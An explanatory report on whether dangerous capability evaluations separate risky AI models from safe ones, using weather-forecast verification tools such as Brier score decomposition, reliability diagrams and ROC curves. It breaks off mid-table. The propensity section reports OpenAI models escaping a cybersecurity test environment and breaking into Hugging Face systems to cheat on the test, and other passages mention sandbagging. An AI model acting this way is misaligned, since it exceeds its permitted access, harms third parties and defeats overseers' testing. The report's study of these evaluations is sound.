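# Judging Whether Dangerous Capability Evaluations Separate Risky AI Models from Safe Ones

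## What does it mean for an evaluation to tell risky models from safe ones?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The results help determine whether a model is released, to whom, and with what safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that companies and governments base "highly consequential decisions" about releases partly on these tests, and that the validity of many of the tests is hard to judge.

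An evaluation used for such decisions should give different results for dangerous models and safe ones. This property, called discrimination, matters more than most others. A long, expensive test full of expert-written questions can still lack it, for instance because nearly every model passes or because the wrong models fail.

### From task scores to safeguards

Most of the tests cover a few fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. In biology, a model might answer questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment, and evaluators compare its score with those of trained professionals. Cyber tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice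 system and find hidden information. To test autonomy, evaluators set research engineering problems that human experts have also solved.

A score on such tasks settles little by itself. Evaluators need a threat model, meaning an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. They then need an argument that leads from the score to a conclusion about that threat. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common arguments:

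- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk.
- A bottleneck assessment picks out a skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and the harm, such as laboratory technique, and asks whether the model supplies it. The performance of human experts often serves as the line.
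- A threat simulation plays through a large part of the scenario. Novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for a sequence of laboratory steps, some with the model and some without. The gap between the groups is the uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the model compared with what they can do without it.

Each successive argument takes more resources and generally provides stronger evidence. For a system well behind the leading ones, a developer may need only the comparison with an older model. It may reserve the simulation for a model that has cleared every known bottleneck. In practice the order is looser, and different kinds of test often run in parallel.

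Any such argument ultimately depends on a threshold. Many developers have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without protections. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting promises "if-then commitments". If a model can meaningfully help novices make and use CBRN weapons, for instance, then the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

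OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how evaluation results can lead to stronger safeguards. On August 7, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. By September 3, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

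A dangerous capability evaluation reduces many scores and expert opinions to one of a few possible answers. In the simplest case, the answer is either "flag" (the model needs stronger safeguards) or "pass" (it does not). The evaluation is therefore a way of sorting models, and the standard way to check a sorting method is to count its mistakes.

### Twenty models, five of them dangerous

Suppose that five of 20 models have a dangerous capability, fifteen do not, and someone knows which is which. With real models, hardly anyone knows this. In this example, a test flags five models, four dangerous and one safe, and passes the other fifteen, one dangerous and fourteen safe.

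| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Passed | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Weather forecasters use the same table to check yes/no forecasts such as "rain tomorrow". In the terms of *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, the four flagged dangerous models are hits, the flagged safe model is a false alarm, the dangerous model that passed is a miss, and the fourteen safe models that passed are correct negatives. Machine learning papers use "true positive", "false positive", "false negative" and "true negative" for the same four cells.

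Three numbers describe most of what is going on:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous models that the test flags: 4/5 = 0.80.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of safe models that the test flags: 1/15 = 0.067.
- The **base rate** is the share of dangerous models in the group: 5/20 = 0.25.

The base rate is a property of the group of models and doesn't depend on the test. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate are how often the test flags risky models and safe models, respectively, and each is calculated from a single column of the table.

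Reading *across* a row gives a different measure. *Forecast verification* separates the false alarm *rate* from the false alarm *ratio*, which is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmless. Here the ratio is 1/5 = 0.20, three times the rate. The 20-model table makes the two readings easy to confuse because the number of flagged models happens to equal the number of dangerous ones, so 4/5 is both the share of dangerous models that the test flags and the share of flagged models that are dangerous. The two shares differ in the site's made-up year of rain forecasts, where the forecaster predicts rain on 120 days, 82 of them are wet, and 105 days are wet in all. The share of wet days with a correct forecast is 82/105 = 0.78, and the share of rain forecasts that came true is 82/120 = 0.68.

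Sensitivity and the false alarm rate mean little on their own, because a test can score perfectly on either one without separating risky models from safe ones. Flagging every model gives a sensitivity of 1 but also a false alarm rate of 1, and passing every model makes both rates 0. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the sensitivity gives 0 in both of these cases, and 0.80 − 0.067 = 0.73 for the test in the table. Forecasters call this difference the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant and use it to measure how well a forecast separated events from non-events.

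### Why accuracy misleads

The most natural summary of the table is probably accuracy, the share of models that the test got right. The test is right about 4 + 14 = 18 of the 20 models, or 90%. But a "test" that passed every model without looking at it would still be 75% accurate, because it would be right about all fifteen safe models while missing all five dangerous ones.

The problem gets worse as dangerous models get rarer. Suppose the group contains another 180 safe models, so that 5 out of 200 are dangerous, and the test works as well as before. It still flags four of the five dangerous models and one in fifteen of the 195 safe ones, which is 13. It classifies 4 + 182 = 186 models correctly, or 93%, while passing every model would be correct 97.5% of the time. Judged by accuracy, a developer would do better to pass every model without testing, even though the test's sensitivity, its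 false alarm rate and the difference between them haven't changed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), which scores predictors of risk in AI agents, also warns that when most cases are harmless, correct negatives can keep accuracy high while the predictor misses much of the risk.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. With the same 20 models, a cautious test might flag all five dangerous models and two safe ones, while a lenient test might flag three dangerous models and no safe ones. Each test makes two mistakes, so each is 90% accurate. But the lenient test leaves two dangerous models without extra safeguards, while the cautious test adds unnecessary safeguards to two safe models.

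Most people who run these evaluations would rather test a safe model unnecessarily than miss a harmful capability. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may deliberately send too many models on for further testing for this reason. Similarly, airport forecasters can be justified in predicting fog too often because the consequences of missing it are so serious. This is a sensible way to pick a threshold, but it doesn't make the test any better at separating risky models from safe ones, and a developer who flags nearly every model out of caution is barely using the test to decide which models need more scrutiny.

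### Calibration is a separate matter

Evaluators sometimes state a probability, such as "a 25% chance that this model is dangerous", rather than just flagging or passing the model. Two independent things can then go wrong.

Calibration, also called reliability in forecast verification, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an evaluator assigns a 10% risk to many models, about one in ten of them should turn out to be dangerous. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate dangerous models from safe ones, whether or not they match the observed frequencies.

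An evaluator who runs no tests and gives each of the 20 models a 25% risk of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated, because five of the 20, or exactly 25%, are dangerous. But 20 identical risk estimates can't help a developer decide which models need stronger safeguards. The equivalent in meteorology is to forecast the long-run average frequency of rain every day, which *Forecast verification* describes as having no discrimination at all between events and non-events.

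A second evaluator might give every dangerous model a 4% risk and every safe model a 1% risk. These probabilities are far too low overall, because they add up to about a third of one dangerous model in a group that has five. But every dangerous model still has a higher number than every safe one, so a developer who drew the line at 2% would sort all 20 correctly.

The second evaluator's fault is much easier to fix. Anyone who learns how the cases turned out can replace "4%" with a high number and "1%" with a low one without changing the ranking, though in practice the hard part is finding out which models were dangerous. This can't fix the first evaluator's fault, because every model received the same "25%" and would receive the same replacement. A single overall score, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes), combines the two faults,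 so an evaluator can score well without separating dangerous models from safe ones well.

Another reason to put discrimination first is that it can be assessed directly from scores, which are what most dangerous capability evaluations produce. It only requires checking whether dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones. Calibration can't be assessed until someone converts the scores into probabilities, because a score of 62% on a virology test, for example, is not a probability.

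### Three things "risky" can mean

People use "risky model" to mean at least three different things, so the table's column headings, "dangerous" and "safe", are ambiguous. A test can be good at finding one kind of risky model and poor at finding another.

In the plainest sense, a risky model is one that has the dangerous capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The account includes that condition because a model can fail a task that it is able to do. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on a biology test and still have knowledge that a determined user might extract. The framework therefore separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). This is why some developers keep versions of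 their models with fewer safety restrictions purely for testing, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, and why evaluators check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

"Risky" can also refer to what a model is inclined to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it *tends* to do. A dangerous capability and a tendency to misbehave can each occur without the other. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model may be dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful and threaten nobody. Both capability and propensity played a part in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity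 evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, warns that many evaluations conflate capability with propensity when the situations they present vary in difficulty. A model that doesn't carry out an act of sabotage in a simulated office may be unwilling to do it, or may not be good enough at sabotage.

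Finally, a model may count as risky because releasing it would raise expected harm. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and marginal risk as the amount a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Risk in this sense depends on many factors outside the model, including who gets access, what safeguards surround it, and what attackers can already do. CSIS uses the image of a ladder on which a state weapons programme already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same model helps them by different amounts. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges.

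The choice of meaning changes the numbers even if the test stays the same. Suppose that two of the four dangerous models that the test flagged sit behind safeguards so strong that releasing them would add almost no harm. They count as hits under the capability meaning but as false alarms under the expected-harm meaning. The group now has three risky models, two of which the test flags, and 17 safe ones, three of which it flags. Sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.67, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.067 to 0.18. Readers therefore can't interpret such figures without knowing which meaning of "risky" was used.

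From here on, this report focuses mainly on capability, because these evaluations aim to measure it and most of the thresholds refer to it. So a "dangerous" or "risky" model means one that has the capability being tested. Evidence about how models behave, including whether they deceive, sabotage or break rules, is labelled as behaviour.

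## How are calibration and discrimination measured separately?

Weather forecasters learned to measure calibration and discrimination separately long before AI evaluators needed to. The standard method starts from the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Written as a formula, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

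Here $N$ is the number of cases and $p_i$ is the probability stated for case $i$. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened (here, if the model is dangerous) and 0 if it didn't. A 60% risk stated for a dangerous model adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the sum, and the same 60% stated for a safe model adds 0.36. The best possible score is 0, and the worst is 1, for an evaluator who is certain and wrong every time.

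Some authors add the squared errors for both answers, "dangerous" and "safe", which doubles every number. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) does this, so a score of 0.20 in that paper is 0.10 on the scale used here.

Squaring the error gives evaluators the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluator reports $x$, the expected squared error is 0.1875 + (x − 0.25)², which is lowest when $x$ is 0.25. Without the squaring, the expected error would be 0.25 + 0.5x, which is lowest when $x$ is 0, so an evaluator who wanted a good score would report no risk. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected result. *Reliability, Sufficiency,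 and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) notes that Brier already recognised the importance of this property.

### Three evaluators and the same 20 models

Five of the 20 models from before are dangerous, and we again suppose that someone knows which. Evaluator A runs no tests and gives every model a 25% chance of being dangerous. Evaluators B and C run the same tests and sort the models into the same three groups, but they give the groups different probabilities.

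| Group | Models | Dangerous | Observed frequency | B's stated risk | C's stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Middle | 5 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| High | 5 | 4 | 80% | 60% | 5% |

The high group has the same make-up as the five models that the pass/flag test flagged earlier, four dangerous and one safe.

A's Brier score is 0.1875, B's is 0.0975 and C's is 0.2288. C does worse than A, who knows nothing about any particular model. Yet a developer would much rather have C's report, because C has put four of the five dangerous models in one small group and ten safe models in another. The Brier score alone doesn't show this separation.

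### Splitting the score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to break the score into parts that separate calibration from discrimination. His method groups cases by their stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ cases with stated probability $P_k$, and the event happened in a share $f_k$ of them. The base rate over all cases is $b$.

Start inside one group. The error on a single case has two pieces:

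$$y_i - P_k = (y_i - f_k) + (f_k - P_k)$$

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross-product disappears, because $y_i - f_k$ averages to zero within the group by the definition of $f_k$. The average of $(y_i - f_k)^2$ is $f_k(1-f_k)$, the variance of a set of zeros and ones. The group's mean squared error is therefore

$$(P_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1 - f_k)$$

For B's high group this gives (0.6 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. They are 0.16 for each of the four dangerous models and 0.36 for the one safe model, which add up to 1.00, or 0.20 per model.

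The next step is to average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the cases. The result has two parts. One measures how far the stated numbers are from the observed frequencies, and the other is the average variance within the groups. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits this two-part version to Frederick Sanders in 1963.

Murphy's further step was to split that leftover variance. The variance of all the outcomes together is $b(1-b)$, and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. So the variance within groups is $b(1-b)$ minus the variance between them, and the whole score becomes

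$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term (Murphy's "reliability") is a penalty that is 0 when every stated probability equals the observed frequency and grows with the square of the gap between them. Resolution has a minus sign because it is a credit. It is large when the groups have very different shares of dangerous models, and 0 when every group has the same share as the whole. The stated probabilities $P_k$ don't appear in the resolution term and only determine which cases are grouped together.

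For B, the calibration term is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.0175. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.55² = 0.1075.

| Evaluator | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.1875 |
| B | 0.0175 | 0.1075 | 0.1875 | 0.0175 − 0.1075 + 0.1875 = 0.0975 |
| C | 0.1488 | 0.1075 | 0.1875 | 0.1488 − 0.1075 + 0.1875 = 0.2288 |

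B and C have the same resolution. C's entire disadvantage is in the calibration term, and nearly all of that (0.1406 of 0.1488) comes from assigning a 5% probability of danger to a group in which 80% of the models were dangerous.

The same three numbers can be found without the algebra. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows that they are differences between the scores of three forecasts: the one issued, a relabelled one that replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency of its group, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Relabelling turns both B's and C's probabilities into 0%, 20% and 80%, which score 0.08. A's forecast is the base-rate forecast, and it scores 0.1875.

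- The calibration term is what relabelling would save: 0.0975 − 0.08 = 0.0175 for B, and 0.2288 − 0.08 = 0.1488 for C.
- Resolution is how far the relabelled forecast beats the base rate: 0.1875 − 0.08 = 0.1075 for both.
- Uncertainty is the base-rate forecast's own score, 0.1875.

Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the general result that relabelling scores can improve only the calibration term. To recover information the scores have lost, an evaluator has to change the scores themselves.

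### What belongs to the cases

Uncertainty is the same for all three evaluators because it depends only on the base rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the models are dangerous, and falls to 0 when all or none of them are. Merkle and Hartman describe it as a property of the forecasting environment, not of the forecaster. A larger value means evaluators have more room to improve on the base rate, not that they performed worse.

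The name can mislead, because the 0.08 that B and C still score after relabelling may reflect missing information rather than chance that no evaluator could remove. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that what looks irreducible depends on the information available. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event happens in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. A forecaster who can't tell the kinds apart and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell them apart scores 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from missing information, though it looks like bad luck to the first forecaster.

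Dangerous capabilities are probably an extreme case of this. Whether a model can already do something is mostly settled, even if the evaluator doesn't know the answer, unlike tomorrow's rain, which may still be partly undetermined today. If so, better tests could in principle remove most of the remaining 0.08.

### Skill compared with the base rate

Because uncertainty differs between groups of cases, raw Brier scores from different groups aren't comparable. The usual remedy is the Brier skill score:

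$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}$$

With the base-rate forecast as the reference, the skill score equals resolution minus the calibration term, divided by uncertainty. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast only as good as the base rate scores 0. A's skill is 0, B's is 1 − 0.0975/0.1875 = 0.48, and C's is −0.22. Relabelling would raise both B's and C's skill to 0.57.

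The correction matters most when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 180 more safe models join the 20, as in the accuracy example, and B's tests sort safe models in the same proportions as before. The low group now has 130 models with none dangerous, the middle group has 53 with one dangerous, and the high group has 17 with four dangerous. B's Brier score improves from 0.0975 to 0.0590, but a forecaster who gave every model a 2.5% chance of being dangerous would now score 0.0244, so B's skill falls from 0.48 to −1.42. This is mainly because B's probabilities suited a population in which a quarter of the models were dangerous, and now only 24% of the models that B puts at 60% are dangerous. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer an event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. It also warns that the skill score is unstable in small data sets and that rarer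 events need larger samples.

The base rate can also be too easy a baseline to beat. Siegert suggests using whatever forecast people would turn to if the one being judged were unavailable, and illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. When Siegert replaced the long-run average with a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin (on a score for temperatures rather than yes/no events). Much of the apparent skill therefore came from information that the previous summer's temperature already provided.

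AI models also show a strong trend, with newer models tending to be riskier. An evaluator who rated every new model riskier than every old one would have some resolution without testing anything, so a fair reference forecast should at least account for a model's release date or general ability.

Pooling different dangers creates a similar illusion of discrimination. Suppose an evaluator judges 20 models on both cyber and biology risk, and ten turn out to be dangerous in cyber and two in biology. If the evaluator gives every model a 50% chance of being dangerous in cyber and a 10% chance in biology, the pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.04 and a skill score of 0.19, even though they don't distinguish between models in either field. Merkle and Hartman point out that the standard decompositions assume repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain, and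 don't carry over readily to a mixture of topics.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram also shows Murphy's terms. It plots each group as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Points fall on the corner-to-corner diagonal when calibration is perfect, and on a flat line at the height of the base rate when there is no resolution.

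B's diagram has three points. The first is at 10% on the horizontal axis and 0% on the vertical axis, and the second is at 30% and 20%, so both are 10 percentage points below the diagonal. The third is at 60% and 80%, which is 20 points above the diagonal. So B overstates the risk of the low and middle groups and understates the risk of the high one. C's points have the same three heights, but their horizontal positions are 1%, 2% and 5%, so they form an almost vertical column near the left edge. The top point is 75 percentage points above the diagonal. A's diagram has a single point at 25% on both axes, where the diagonal crosses the base-rate line.

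On the diagram, the calibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, with each point weighted by its share of the models. Resolution is the same weighted average for distances to the base-rate line. Moving a point sideways changes its distance to the diagonal but not its distance to the base-rate line, and B's diagram differs from C's only in the horizontal positions of the points. A group adds to the skill score if its point is nearer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line. B's low and high groups do, but its middle group doesn't, because its point is 10 percentage points from the diagonal and only 5 from the base-rate line.

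Most diagrams include a small histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability. The histogram shows how much weight each point carries. Without it, a reader couldn't tell that one of the three points stands for ten models. It also shows sharpness, the tendency to state probabilities near 0 or 1 rather than near the average. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator's forecasts can be sharp but wrong.

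#### How many bins?

B used only three different numbers, which made the grouping easy. An evaluator who states 7%, 12%, 13% and so on may never use the same number twice. Under the formula, each model then forms its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. In the 20-model example, resolution would be 0.1875, the maximum, regardless of which numbers the evaluator stated.

To measure calibration, analysts gather nearby probabilities into bins, and the result can depend heavily on how they do it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Binning can also stop the usual three terms of the Brier score decomposition from adding up to the score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra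 Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two more terms are needed to account for the variation inside bins. In their 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score when there were few bins.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to set the bins from the data, so nobody has to pick how many to use. The method assumes that a higher stated risk should never go with a lower observed frequency. It sorts the cases by stated probability, and whenever a frequency is lower than the one before it, it merges the two groups and averages their outcomes, repeating until no frequency falls. Suppose six models have stated risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70%, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The outcome falls only between 20% and 35%, so those two models form a bin with a frequency of ½,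 and the sequence becomes 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Long flat stretches in the resulting curve are a sign of weak discrimination, because they cover a range of stated risks over which the estimated frequency doesn't change.

The Niamey forecasts include a real counterpart of evaluator C. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast, produced by running a weather model 52 times, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored. A statistically corrected version had a better Brier score, 0.232, because the correction cut the calibration term from 0.066 to 0.018. But the correction also reduced resolution from 0.044 to 0.030. Anyone who chose between the two forecasts by Brier score alone would have picked the one that was worse at telling wet days from dry ones.

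#### Is the gap real?

With so few models, some distance from the diagonal is inevitable. In 2007 Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed adding consistency bars, which show how far the points would stray by chance if the stated probabilities were exactly right. To draw the bars, an evaluator simulates outcomes from those probabilities many times and marks the range in which the frequencies usually fall.

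B assigns each of the five models in its high group a 60% probability of being dangerous. If that were right, four or more of the five would be dangerous about 34% of the time, and a 90% interval for the number of dangerous models would run from one to five. The results for B's other two groups are just as unsurprising, so there is no good evidence that B is miscalibrated. For C's high group, where the assigned probability is 5%, the same calculation gives about 3 in 100,000, so five models are enough to show that 5% was wrong.

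Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish these bars from confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true frequencies may be. Both assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful for AI models because several may be versions of one another.

### Resolution is not quite discrimination

To measure resolution, we take the models that received a given number and count how many were dangerous. To measure discrimination, we start with the dangerous and the safe models and look at the numbers they received. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, show that both can be derived from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which contains all the information about B's performance. Here, that distribution is a count of models for each combination of number and outcome.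 They describe two ways of splitting it.

The calibration-refinement factorization works by rows, using how often the evaluator gives each number and how often the event happens when they do. The likelihood-base rate factorization works by columns, using how common the event is and how often the evaluator gives each number when it happens and when it doesn't. For example, four of the 20 models are safe and in B's middle group. By rows, that share is 5/20 (the share of models in the middle group) times 4/5 (the share of the middle group that is safe). By columns, it is 15/20 (the share of models that are safe) times 4/15 (the share of safe models that are in the middle group). Both products equal 0.20.

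The columns show discrimination directly. B puts none of the dangerous models in the low group, 20% in the middle and 80% in the high group. It puts 67% of the safe models in the low group, 27% in the middle and 7% in the high group. The less these two distributions overlap, the better B discriminates. If they were identical, the stated risk would carry no information about whether a model is dangerous, and resolution would be 0.

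Short of that point, resolution can change even when discrimination does not. Adding 180 safe models, as above, leaves both of B's columns unchanged, so B's tests separate dangerous models from safe ones as well as before. But resolution falls from 0.1075 to 0.0042. Part of this drop occurs because uncertainty shrinks from 0.1875 to 0.0244, but resolution also falls as a share of uncertainty, from 57% to 17%. Comparing two evaluations by their resolution is therefore fair only if they were run on groups with similar base rates.

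Resolution also ignores whether the riskier group received the higher forecast. Suppose an evaluator sorts the models as B does but swaps the labels, giving 60% to the low group and 10% to the high one. Four of the five dangerous models now have the lowest stated risk. The Brier score is a very poor 0.385, but resolution is still 0.1075 because the groups haven't changed. Isotonic regression detects the reversal. It merges all 20 models into one bin with a frequency of 25%, so its version of resolution is 0.

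Vieira gives a formula for splitting the Brier score by columns, which includes a term called "discrimination". This term depends on the gap between the average risk stated for dangerous models and the average for safe ones. These averages are 54% and 19% for B, and 4.4% and 1.5% for C. The term is 0.0234 for B and 0.0002 for C, though the two sorted the models identically. It measures how far apart the stated risks are, so C's mistake about scale affects it. The area under the ROC curve is a better measure for checking whether an evaluation separates risky models from safe ones, because it uses only the ranking.

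The terminology in this literature is confusing. Merkle and Hartman use "discrimination" for Murphy's resolution term, and Dimitriadis and colleagues use it for their version of that term. It helps to check whether a paper's discrimination figure comes from grouping the cases by forecast or by outcome.

### Other scores

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score, not just squared error, splits into uncertainty, resolution and a calibration term, for any finite number of possible outcomes. Uncertainty is the expected score of the base-rate forecast. Resolution is the average distance from the base rate to the relabelled forecast, and the calibration term is the average distance from the stated forecast to the relabelled one. The choice of score only changes how distance is measured.

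The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, A gets 0.562, B gets 0.332 and C gets 0.806. B and C again share the same resolution, 0.312, and the order of the three evaluators is unchanged. The two scores differ most at extreme probabilities. An evaluator who states a 0% risk for a model that proves dangerous gets a penalty of 1 for that model under the Brier score, but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Someone who thinks false certainty about safety is the worst mistake may prefer the logarithmic score.

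Bröcker also shows that one evaluator has at least as much resolution as another under *every* such score if the first could imitate the second's reports using its own, adding randomness if necessary. This applies whenever an evaluator reduces detailed results to a pass or a flag, since anyone with the details could do the same. A simplified report can therefore never have more resolution than the results behind it. For example, if B reports only "flag" for the high group and "pass" for the rest, resolution falls slightly, from 0.1075 to 0.1008.

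### Small samples distort the terms

The figures for A, B and C describe these particular 20 models. Evaluators usually want to know how the same method would do on the next 20, and the figures are biased estimates of that. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) found that the standard formulas overestimate the calibration term, underestimate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. It also proved that no unbiased decomposition exists.

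The calibration term is inflated because the observed frequency in a small group varies by chance, and any departure from the predicted probability, up or down, has a positive square. If an evaluator's 60% is exactly right, the squared gap in a group of five still averages 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.048. B's high group had a squared gap of 0.04, which is less than a perfectly calibrated evaluator should expect.

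Ferro and Fricker's correction subtracts an estimate of this noise. For B, that estimate is 0.02, which is more than the calibration term of 0.0175, so the corrected value is −0.0025. A squared distance can't be negative, so B's miscalibration is best read as indistinguishable from zero, as the consistency bars suggested. The correction also lowers B's resolution from 0.1075 to 0.097. C's calibration term only falls from 0.149 to 0.129.

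Relabelling has the same problem. It appeared to cut B's score from 0.0975 to 0.08, but the new labels were scored on the same models they were fitted to. Suppose B's original 10%, 30% and 60% were the true probabilities, and the 20 outcomes differed from them only by chance. On fresh models, the original labels would then have an expected score of 0.1575, while the new labels of 0%, 20% and 80% would have a worse one, 0.175. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the decomposition computed from a sample overstates what recalibration can achieve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the new labels on held-out data, which is hard to spare when there are only 20 models.

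Correcting the bias in an estimate of calibration doesn't remove the scatter. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated a forecaster whose true calibration term was 0.034, in 100 trials of 250 forecasts each. The standard formula overestimated this term by 0.003 on average, and the corrected formula underestimated it by about 0.001. But with either formula, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012 across trials, more than a third of the true value. Evaluators of frontier models have far fewer than 250 cases with known answers, so for them this scatter is likely to be a bigger problem than the bias.

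## What does a ROC curve show that a single threshold hides?

At a single threshold, the pass/flag test on the 20 models caught four of the five dangerous ones and flagged one of the fifteen safe ones. A lower threshold would probably have caught more dangerous models and flagged more safe ones, but these two results don't show how many more. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every threshold, so a reader can judge how well the scores separate dangerous models from safe ones without relying on one choice of threshold.

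The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed to study how well people and instruments pick signals out of noise, for instance on a military radar screen. In the basic model, described by Mason (1999) in *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, an observer reports a signal whenever the weight of evidence passes a cut-off. The evidence tends to be stronger when a signal is present, but its range overlaps with the range when there is no signal, so any cut-off produces some mistakes. A jumpy radar operator with a lower cut-off may report more real aircraft than a calm one who is just as good at telling aircraft from noise.

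Ian Mason brought the method into weather forecasting in the early 1980s, and his 1982 paper was the field's first refereed paper on it. Glahn (2004) suggests this may have been the most important event in the field's literature after Murphy and Winkler's general framework.

Mason's example is a set of 364 rain forecasts for Canberra between 1987 and 1995, issued at 6 a.m. for that afternoon. Someone who took precautions whenever the forecast was 50% or higher would have been ready for 28% of the wet afternoons and prepared needlessly on 4% of the dry ones. Acting at 10% or higher would have raised those figures to 93% and 51%. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but a report that gave only one of these pairs would make them look prone to either missing rain or raising false alarms.

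### Building the curve for evaluator B

Evaluator B, who gave the 20 models risks of 10%, 30% or 60%, has three possible thresholds, plus the option of flagging nothing.

| Flag models rated at least | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (flag none) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
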